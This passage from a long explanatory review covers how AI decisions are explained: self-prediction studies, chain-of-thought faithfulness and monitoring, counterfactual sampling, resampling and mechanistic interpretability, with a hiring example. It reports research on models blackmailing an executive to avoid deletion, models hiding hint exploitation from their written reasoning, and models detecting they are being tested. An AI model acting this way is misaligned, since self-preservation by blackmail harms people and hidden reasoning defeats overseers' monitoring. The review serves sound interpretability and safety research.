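A model can also describe its general tendencies, such as how often it would give in when a user disputes a correct answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such predictions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The study also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

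| Information in the question | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The difference in the second row is within the margin of error, so asking about the model itself gave no detectable advantage. A model's behaviour correlated better with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) than with its own predictions. In some evaluations, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly reflect general knowledge about AI assistants.

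Models also predicted better behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less secure than their main finding. Still, if a model tells an employer that it wouldn't discriminate, its answer is weak evidence.

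Experiments on single responses have been more favourable. Blandfort and Pawar describe work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict properties of their own responses and interpreted the result as evidence that the models have privileged access to themselves. They also cite Lindsey's 2025 study at Anthropic, which reported that models have some ability to detect their internal states, meaning the numbers the network computes between input and output. More capable models were better at this.

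These findings can all be true. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a model to report a property of one response because that property may be present in the calculation that produces the response. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any single calculation. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, predictions improved on narrow tasks, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier versions. The distinction between single responses and rates may also explain why Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanations, since their test concerned specific decisions and very similar cases.

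### When an incomplete account is enough

Several researchers object that hint tests set too high a standard for a chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because there's no reason to expect a network's whole computation to fit into a step-by-step story. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that Turpin and colleagues' experiment rules out the idea that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, but that the reasoning could still have a large influence.

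In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR recommends thinking of the chain as a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks that need planning or memory. A model can copy a professor's answer given in the prompt without using the scratchpad, so its chain may never mention the professor. But if a clue gives the answer only after several steps of calculation, a model that can't do them all internally has to write some of them down.

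The results fit this account. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes questions that models could answer only by using a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the chain of thought. This is a strong reason to keep reading chains of thought for complicated misbehaviour, such as planning an attack. It is less reassuring in the employer's case, because a bias against career gaps could affect a verdict without any written steps.

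Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity to monitor models "new and fragile" in the title of a 2025 paper that Davies and Bearman cite. Training is one threat to it, because if developers penalise certain content in the chain, a model may learn to leave out that content and continue the behaviour it describes. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found a related problem without such penalties. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints did so more often, but mentioned it in their chains less than 2% of the time.

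Monitoring also becomes less useful as models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report how much better a monitor detects harmful behaviour when it can read the chain as well as the model's actions. They also recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the raw chains, which developers are reluctant to share, partly because competitors could use them for training. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, and said the new model could complete a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought.

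## Explaining an output that was drawn at random

Suppose a model returns yes in 46 of 100 runs on the same job application, and the employer wants to know why this morning's run returned yes. A full answer has to explain both why the probability of yes was about 46% and why this run returned yes when most of the others returned no. The application, weights and settings were the same in all 100 runs, so they can explain only the probability. If numerical effects played no part, the random draws explain why this run differed from most of the others.

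### What the explanation is about

Even the probability can mean several things. The table uses the earlier invented application, in which the model writes "strong" or "weak" and then a verdict.

| Target of the explanation | Value in the example | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token | Yes has 0.8 after "strong" | All the text before the token, including the model's own words |
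| Probability of a whole text | "strong, yes" has 0.56 | Anything that affects the wording or the verdict |
| One answer against another | After "strong", yes is 4 times as likely as no | Anything that favours yes over no at that point |
| Distribution of outcomes | 59% yes, 41% no | The application, the weights and the settings |

Attribution scores depend on which output is being explained. In the earlier example, the scores for the token "yes" may go mostly to the word "strong". Scores for a page-long answer mostly concern its wording, because the same verdict in other words is a different text. An applicant who asks why she was rejected is usually asking about the distribution of outcomes, which the employer can only estimate by running the model repeatedly. An estimate of 46% from 100 runs has a margin of error of about 10 points.

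The chance of a yes also changes during a run. In the example, it starts at 59%, rises to 80% once the model has written "strong", and reaches 100% once the software has drawn the verdict. An explanation of a single run can include how much each step changed the chance.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the luck

The employer might also ask whether the same run would have produced a "yes" if the application had shown a career gap. Running the model on the edited application with new random numbers shows how the gap affects the probability, but not what would have happened in the original run. To find that out, the software has to apply the original random draws to the new probabilities.

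Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. The software gives each token i a random number g_i and picks the token with the largest value of

log p_i + g_i, where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

Here u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. The method selects each token with exactly its probability p_i. The selected token is also the one with the smallest value of (−log u_i) / p_i. This value behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i, so token i has the smallest value with probability p_i.

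Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and random numbers 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3. A change to the prompt then moves the probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Token | Original prompt | Changed prompt, same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.408 + 0.1 = −0.308 | −0.223 + 0.1 = −0.123 |
| B | −1.406 + 1.5 = 0.094 | −1.897 + 1.5 = −0.397 |
| C | −2.408 + 0.3 = −2.108 | −2.996 + 0.3 = −2.696 |

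The original prompt gives B and the changed prompt gives A. With this sampler, the change to the prompt caused the output to change, because nothing else was different.

If a new run starts partway through an edited answer, reusing the original seed matches the random numbers to different positions in the text than before. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the state of the random number generator at every step. They tested the method on answers to 2,000 questions by replacing one word and regenerating the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the old random numbers than when they drew new ones.

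They also had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated what followed. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, but when they changed men to women, most incomes stayed the same or fell, and when they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose. Comparing the two medians would have missed this effect. The experiment was small, though, with only 114 fictional people.

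Often nobody has saved the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) shows how to draw random numbers that are consistent with an existing text. The software draws a winning total for the token that actually appeared, then draws a lower total for every other token, and subtracts each token's log-probability from its total to get the random numbers. Many sets of random numbers fit the same text, so the result is a distribution of possible texts. If a log shows only that the model chose B in the example above, the changed prompt would give B again with probability 0.61 and A with probability 0.39. A completely new run would give B with probability 0.15.

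### Same probabilities, different counterfactual

These answers depend on the sampler. Suppose the software instead uses the line from 0 to 1 described earlier, with the tokens in the order A, B, C. The range for B is originally 0.665 to 0.910. After the change, the range for A extends to 0.80, so 55% of the draws that produced B would now produce A, compared with 39% under the Gumbel method.

The order of the tokens on the line also matters. With the order B, C, A, the number 0.17 originally selects B. After the change, B covers only 0 to 0.15 and C covers 0.15 to 0.20, so the same number selects C, even though the change almost halved C's probability. We can't tell from ordinary runs which counterfactual is right, because a given token has the same probability under all these samplers.

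The Gumbel method rules out the odd switch from B to C because it has a property called counterfactual stability. The choice can move to another token only if the change raised that token's probability relative to the original token's. Here the change multiplied B's probability by 0.61 and C's by 0.56, so the choice can't move from B to C. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler adds independent noise to a fixed score for each token and picks the highest total, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities for three or more tokens. They acknowledge that samplers of other forms can also be stable and would give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues note that top-p and top-k sampling can break the guarantee of stability.

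Stability also favours the original wording, because the method always raises the probability of the observed token, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out. This helps when the aim is a similar text, as in *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which rewrites student work to match a different score. It's less suitable for an audit. For example, if a hiring service used the line method, a Gumbel counterfactual would not necessarily match what that service would have returned. An auditor should replay the service's own sampler where possible, and otherwise state which sampler the answer assumes.

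### Resampling from each sentence

Resampling means generating many continuations from a chosen point in a text. It can show where in a chain of thought an outcome became likely. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it on 20 chains of thought for ten mathematics problems. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. They then compared the final answers:

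importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a)), where the sum is over all answers a. It is zero if P and Q are identical.

The formula counts only replacements that differ in meaning from S. In the job application, the chance of a yes is 80% after "strong" and 10% after "weak", which gives "strong" an importance of 1.15. Without this restriction, 70% of the replacements would be "strong" again, and the importance of "strong" would be only 0.11.

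An older method cuts the chain short at each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations seemed to matter most. With resampling, the most important sentences were those where the model made a plan or doubted earlier steps. A calculation may be essential to the answer but have little effect on the odds of that answer, because the model would have done the calculation in almost every continuation after writing the plan.

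A model often repeats a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) handle this by resampling from the deleted sentence and searching the new text for a similar one. If they find one, they resample again from there. They call the number of rounds before the idea stops coming back its resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

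### Stated motives with little effect

Macar and colleagues applied this to a test scenario by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. In the scenario, a model acts as an assistant that reads a company's emails. The emails show that an executive is about to delete the model and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmail him, and their chains of thought contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

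The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four rounds of deletion. Removing them entirely gave an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and equally likely, 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points in the probability of blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The simpler measure, which lets deleted ideas return, had shown little difference between categories.

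The experiment tests whether the written motive affects the decision. It doesn't show that the models lacked the motive, since the emails about the deletion were still in the prompt and could influence the network without a sentence stating the motive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive.

They also tried adding sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had average effects close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail completely. Experiments that insert outside text, like those of von Recum and colleagues, may therefore underestimate how much a chain of thought matters. But the two kinds of sentence also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model's own sentences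 had larger effects because they fit the context more naturally.

### How a hint and a name change the reasoning

Resampling can also reveal the influence of something that the chain never mentions. Macar and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on multiple-choice questions, 100 times each with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer and 100 times each without it. They kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

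They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied that chain up to a given sentence, and let the model continue 100 times, repeating this for every sentence. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the supplied part got longer, and the share usually rose gradually from sentence to sentence. The word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often in chains written with the hint.

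Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices. Some increase was inevitable, because they had picked chains that ended in the hinted answer. A chain that reached the same wrong answer by chance would also make that answer more likely as it went on. The gradual pace of the increase is more informative, because it suggests that a reader who searches such a chain for one false step may not find it.

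Their CV experiment is closer to the employer's question. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers chose eight prompts with variable answers, on which the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average. They generated 500 chains for each CV and name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. The effect of a group C is the average change in the chance of a yes when one of its sentences appears:

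Effect(C) = average of [ p(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − p(yes | text before it) ]

Sentences that called the candidate overqualified were among those that most lowered the chance of a yes. Mentions of unrelated strengths, such as speaking two languages, often lowered it too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, although a no followed it 99% of the time, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

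The names affected which sentences appeared. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to raise the chance of an interview, although the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, differences in the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on decisions across the eight CVs, but the result was statistically significant for only five. This regression used the sentences that appeared, without resampling, so it is weaker evidence about causes.

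These results can partly answer the employer's question about the 46%. They identify considerations that raise or lower the chance of a yes, including some that a reader could not recognize as biases from any single chain.

### Whether one chain of thought is enough

Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to understand what caused a model's answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) provides some independent support. It studied harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer but then reasons its way to a wrong one. With one chain per problem, this happened on 10 of 367 problems. The researchers then generated eight new chains for each problem. Where the original chain had overthought, 23.8% of the new chains also did, compared with 2.1% where the original had stayed correct. The original chain therefore helped identify which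 problems were risky, but most new chains on the problems where it had overthought did not repeat the failure.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, had seven models continue from many intermediate points in a chain of reasoning and took the most common answer. This was up to 13 percentage points more accurate than the original answer on one set of competition problems and up to 10 on another. Answers that varied widely also tended to indicate a mistake. But the method uses far more computation than a single chain, and the most common answer from the same number of fresh attempts might have been just as accurate.

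*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tested that possibility by comparing continuations from points in a chain with fresh starts that had the same total budget. Fresh attempts could match the value of every point in the chain in all but 1 of 178 cases. This casts doubt on the idea that particular sentences are valuable for solving a problem. A sentence could still change how one run ends, even if a fresh run might reach the same result by another route.

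The number of chains needed depends on the question. One chain that plans blackmail shows a developer that the model can produce such a plan, and is enough reason to stop that run. Estimating how often the model would plan blackmail, or identifying the sentence that led to the plan, requires more chains. These 2026 studies concern problems with correct answers, so they support the general argument but do not replicate the blackmail or hiring results.

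### What resampling costs and where it fails

The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence in one such chain would take roughly 30 million tokens. Even then, the difference between two adjacent estimates would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and about seven of the 144 sentences would show a larger difference by chance alone. The CV experiment reduced the computation by resampling only once per sentence across many chains, which can reveal a model's general tendencies but can't explain one particular run.

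Some methods use less computation than resampling and try to predict or approximate its results. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains small classifiers to identify important sentences from the network's internal activity. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how earlier parts of a chain affected a particular later part, without generating new chains. That is a narrower question than how the outcome would change. Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking the network's attention to one sentence at a time. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, partly because the two methods measure different kinds of influence.

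The results also depend on how the software tests for similarity. It compares the sentences' embeddings and treats two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs. "She has the licence" and "She lacks the licence" share most of their words and could count as similar, in which case the software would discard the most important replacement.

Resampling also requires starting a model from a partial chain of thought. Anyone running an open model can do this, but commercial services often hide the chain. Their customers can still repeat the whole request, but they can't find the sentence where the distribution of outcomes shifted.

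Finally, the method needs outcomes that vary. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and the CV experiment used only prompts with mixed answers. If a model rejects an applicant in all 100 runs, every sentence may have an importance close to zero, even though the model rejected her for a reason. To find that reason, the employer has to change the application, for example by adding the missing licence, and run it another 100 times.

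## Explanations read from inside the network

When a model rejects an applicant in all 100 runs, resampling produces no variation that could help explain the decision, but the network still computes the rejection from something in her application. Researchers who have the weights can record the numbers the network computes between input and output, and try to work out the reason from them. This is called mechanistic interpretability.

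### From neurons to features

For each token, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each number is the activity of one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active on legal citations, Korean text and the names of fruit, for example. So collecting the texts on which a neuron is most active and looking for a common theme often fails to explain it.

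One explanation is superposition. The network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm if only a few of the concepts are present at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts:

- licence: (1, 0)
- experience: (−0.5, 0.87)
- career gap: (−0.5, −0.87)

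The first neuron is negative for both experience and a career gap, so you can't tell them apart from that neuron alone. If the two neurons together show (−0.5, 0.87), the simplest reading is one unit of experience. But one unit of licence, two of experience and one of career gap add up to the same activity. Choosing between these readings requires an assumption, usually that few concepts are active at a time.

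A sparse autoencoder builds this assumption into a second, smaller network, which researchers train on the recorded activity of the first. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the standard form, which is essentially

z = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_pre) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_pre

Here a is the recorded activity and z is a much longer list of feature values. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of a. Training sets the weights W and the constants b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training objective as a combination of reconstruction and sparsity. A common version minimises

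‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the feature values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both readings reconstruct the activity perfectly, but their feature values add up to 1 and 4, so the penalty favours the first reading.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the values of the features it uses. With λ = 0.1, a value of 0.95 for experience gives a slightly lower total loss than the correct value of 1. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature values.

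Sparsity doesn't resolve every ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. The features also come without names, so another language model usually reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "mentions of a professional licence". Researchers score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active.

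### Linking features into a graph

A list of active features does not show which of them affected the output. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, connects features across layers. It trains a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates what parts of the network compute instead of reconstructing their activity. Replacing those parts with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" made of more readable pieces.

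The software then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate output tokens. Each link has a weight that measures how much one node directly contributed to another. Where the transcoder fails to match the original network, the software adds an error node to make up the difference.

A companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The graph contained a path from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. To test this path, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features inside the original model, and the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, this change should have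 had little effect.

In their arithmetic example, the model's description of its own method did not match the computation the researchers traced. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used only the last digits to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together, they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is also correct: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

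Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases therefore show what the method can find when it works, and they are not a random sample of the model's behaviour. Many of the other graphs may have been too tangled to read or have left out the important step, which doesn't mean they were false. The graphs also take the network's attention weights as given, so they do not explain why it moved information from one word to another.

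Error nodes make even a readable graph uncertain. Suppose the logit for "yes" is 2.5, of which the licence contributes 1.0, experience 0.6 and error nodes 0.9. The 0.9 could be one more reason in the applicant's favour, or it could be the sum of +1.9 from something unknown and −1.0 from a career gap. In the second case, the graph would miss the effect of the career gap, which is the influence the employer most needs to know about.

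### Words the model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a different way to read internal activity. Their Jacobian lens translates the activity at any layer into a ranked list of words that it tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

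J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

where h_ℓ,t is the network's activity at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is its activity after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first alters the second. E is an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

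where norm rescales the numbers and W_U turns them into one logit per token, as at the end of an ordinary run.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 in its head. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

The researchers also tested whether these readings affect what the model reports. They asked it to think of an item in a category such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the direction for its choice, such as soccer, with the direction for another item, such as rugby. They then repeated the test with the model's fuller internal pattern for each concept. They split this pattern into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder.

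| What the researchers exchanged | New item reached the model's five likeliest outputs |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% of trials |
| The part of each concept's pattern that lens directions express | 59% |
| The rest of the pattern | 5% |

The part in the second row accounts for only about 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, so a small share of the activity has most of the effect on this kind of report. That part was bound to have some relationship with reporting, because the lens is defined by effects on output words. The comparison with the rest of the pattern is more informative, since all the changes were the same size.

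However, a word's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model didn't use the concept. In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it correctly produced an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, though it had used the property both times. A career gap could similarly affect a hiring decision without the word "gap" appearing. According to Anthropic, models prevented from using this part of their activity still produce fluent text and recall simple facts, which implies that the lens doesn't show much of the computation. The basic lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

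Outside checks are still limited. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the findings with their own theory of how the human brain makes information available for report and see several close similarities. Their commentary draws on several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and some of the later findings came partly in response to their questions, but it is not a replication. In an online discussion, *a global workspace in language models*, people who tried the lens reported words unrelated to the topic, mainly in early layers, which fits the researchers' own warning about those layers.

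### Different seeds, different features

A sparse autoencoder's training starts from random weights. If its features were the network's true building blocks, training from different random weights should produce the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on the activity of one layer, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed for the initial weights differed. An algorithm then paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize their average similarity. It did this twice, once with the weights that detect a feature and once with the weights that reconstruct activity from it. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with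 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. The researchers trained nine autoencoders on the smaller model, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72, but the nearest feature in the second autoencoder was unrelated. So an employer who finds no "career gap" feature in one autoencoder cannot conclude that the network ignores career gaps.

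How much the autoencoders agree depends on their design and training. Those with the sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with the penalty had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement, while adding features reduced it. A feature with no match in a second autoencoder may still be represented there, because the second autoencoder may divide one broad feature into several narrow ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity, and not a complete list of what the model uses.

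### Readable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders would also find readable features in networks that had learned nothing. This is the same idea as the test of heat maps on networks with random weights.

The researchers used Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each block of weights. In another, they randomized everything except the trained token embeddings. They trained autoencoders on every version and picked 100 features from each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each feature, then used the description to judge which words in new examples activated it.

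In many settings, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. A control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random embedding scored close to chance, so the scoring was not broken. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smaller models.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. The word "licence" produces roughly similar activity each time it appears, and an autoencoder can pick this up. "Active on the word licence" is an accurate description of the resulting feature, but the network did not learn it. A description can therefore score highly by predicting when a feature is active, even if the feature is not part of any computation the network learned in training.

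Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers only in the trained networks, as one would expect if their features became more abstract. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The result therefore casts doubt on the usual scores more than on every feature that autoencoders find.

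### Many circuits for one behaviour

One way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then say what each piece of the circuit does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one such explanation passes the standard tests.

They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. This function returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are different ways to compute it from simpler steps, for example:

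- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 readings in which the neurons behaved consistently as logical steps, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as expected under the procedure. They found 159 such places, including some for each procedure.

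As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models could differ from these toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale should explain why.

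Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so software estimates how important each connection is and keeps the most important ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the results are. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its noun. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit each time. The overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index:

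J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

The overlap between circuits averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. Two circuits of 20 connections each with this overlap would share about 14. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. On a task about choosing a later year, the search found a circuit of 28 connections in the tuned Llama model under one setting and a circuit of 10 under another. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three connections. Yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so accuracy was not a good reason to prefer either circuit.

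Part of the instability comes from approximations that reduce the computation the search needs. But when the researchers computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's importance still varied between inputs by about half its average. They caution that unstable results do not prove that several circuits are equally valid, since better estimates might agree more closely. Their measure also counts all connections equally, so the most important connections could be stable even if less important ones vary. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 0.8.

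### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same French research unit, takes its title from a 2009 experiment in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the number of chance results. The paper argues that interpretability methods need similar safeguards, and proposes to compare every finding with the same analysis of randomised networks:

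p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. If 9 out of 100 do as well as the trained network, p is 10/101, or about 0.10, which is weak evidence that training produced the result.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, told positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. For the locations of places, probes on the later layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat those on random networks.

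A layer that fails this test can still contain the information, because the test measures how much the trained network adds beyond what random layers preserve. The words of a review indicate a good deal about its tone, and some of that information remains after the text passes through random layers.

Random networks don't solve the problem of competing explanations, so the paper also proposes a more general definition of a good one. An explanation e should predict the answers to questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain feature were off. Its average error is

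L(e) = E_q[ D(q(C), S_e(q)) ]

where q is a question, q(C) is the network's true answer, S_e(q) is the answer that the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference. Researchers have to specify which questions count, what form an explanation may take and how to measure errors. If several explanations have the same lowest error, they should report all of them.

Suppose a hiring model contains two separate checks for a missing licence, and either is enough to cause a rejection. On ordinary applications the checks always agree, so an explanation that includes only one of them, whichever it is, predicts every decision. Switching off either check alone changes no decisions, which might suggest that neither matters. But if researchers artificially trigger one check on the application of someone with a licence, the model rejects her, and the explanation that includes only the other check is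 wrong. Triggering each check in turn rules out both incomplete explanations. More interventions of the right kind can therefore reduce the ambiguity, though nobody knows in advance which ones a large network will require.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Several researchers reply that explanations can be useful without being unique. If replacing soccer with rugby inside a model changes its answer to rugby, the researchers have learned how to control that answer, even if another description of the network fits equally well. Classical mechanics also has more than one formulation that makes the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept this position as reasonable if the purpose is prediction or control.

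A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a readable feature, but it can still mislead. Changing the network's activity may switch on a pathway it does not normally use. The new answer then shows how the network can produce an answer after the change, which may not be how it produced the original one. This matters little to someone who wants to steer the model, but the rejected applicant needs to know which pathway the network used in her case.

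Internal readings can also help find faults. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit biases in the system that rewarded it, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These faults were easier to find than unknown ones, because people had trained them into the models. In safety tests, the lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model appeared to detect that it was being tested. Removing the corresponding activity sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the tests had otherwise missed. This result is useful even if another method would divide the activity into different concepts.

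*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this practical view, but still asks for a comparison. If a method finds "trick" in a model with malicious training, its users should also check how often it finds "trick" in ordinary models. The paper exempts exploratory work that aims to suggest ideas for later testing. Uniqueness matters most to researchers who believe that a network has one true algorithm, because without it the evidence can't identify that algorithm.

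### From one forward pass to a long answer

An attribution graph describes one forward pass, the run of the network that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Together with a successful intervention, the graph can establish that a feature raised or lowered the probability of a particular token after a particular text. It doesn't explain the random draw that then selects the next token.

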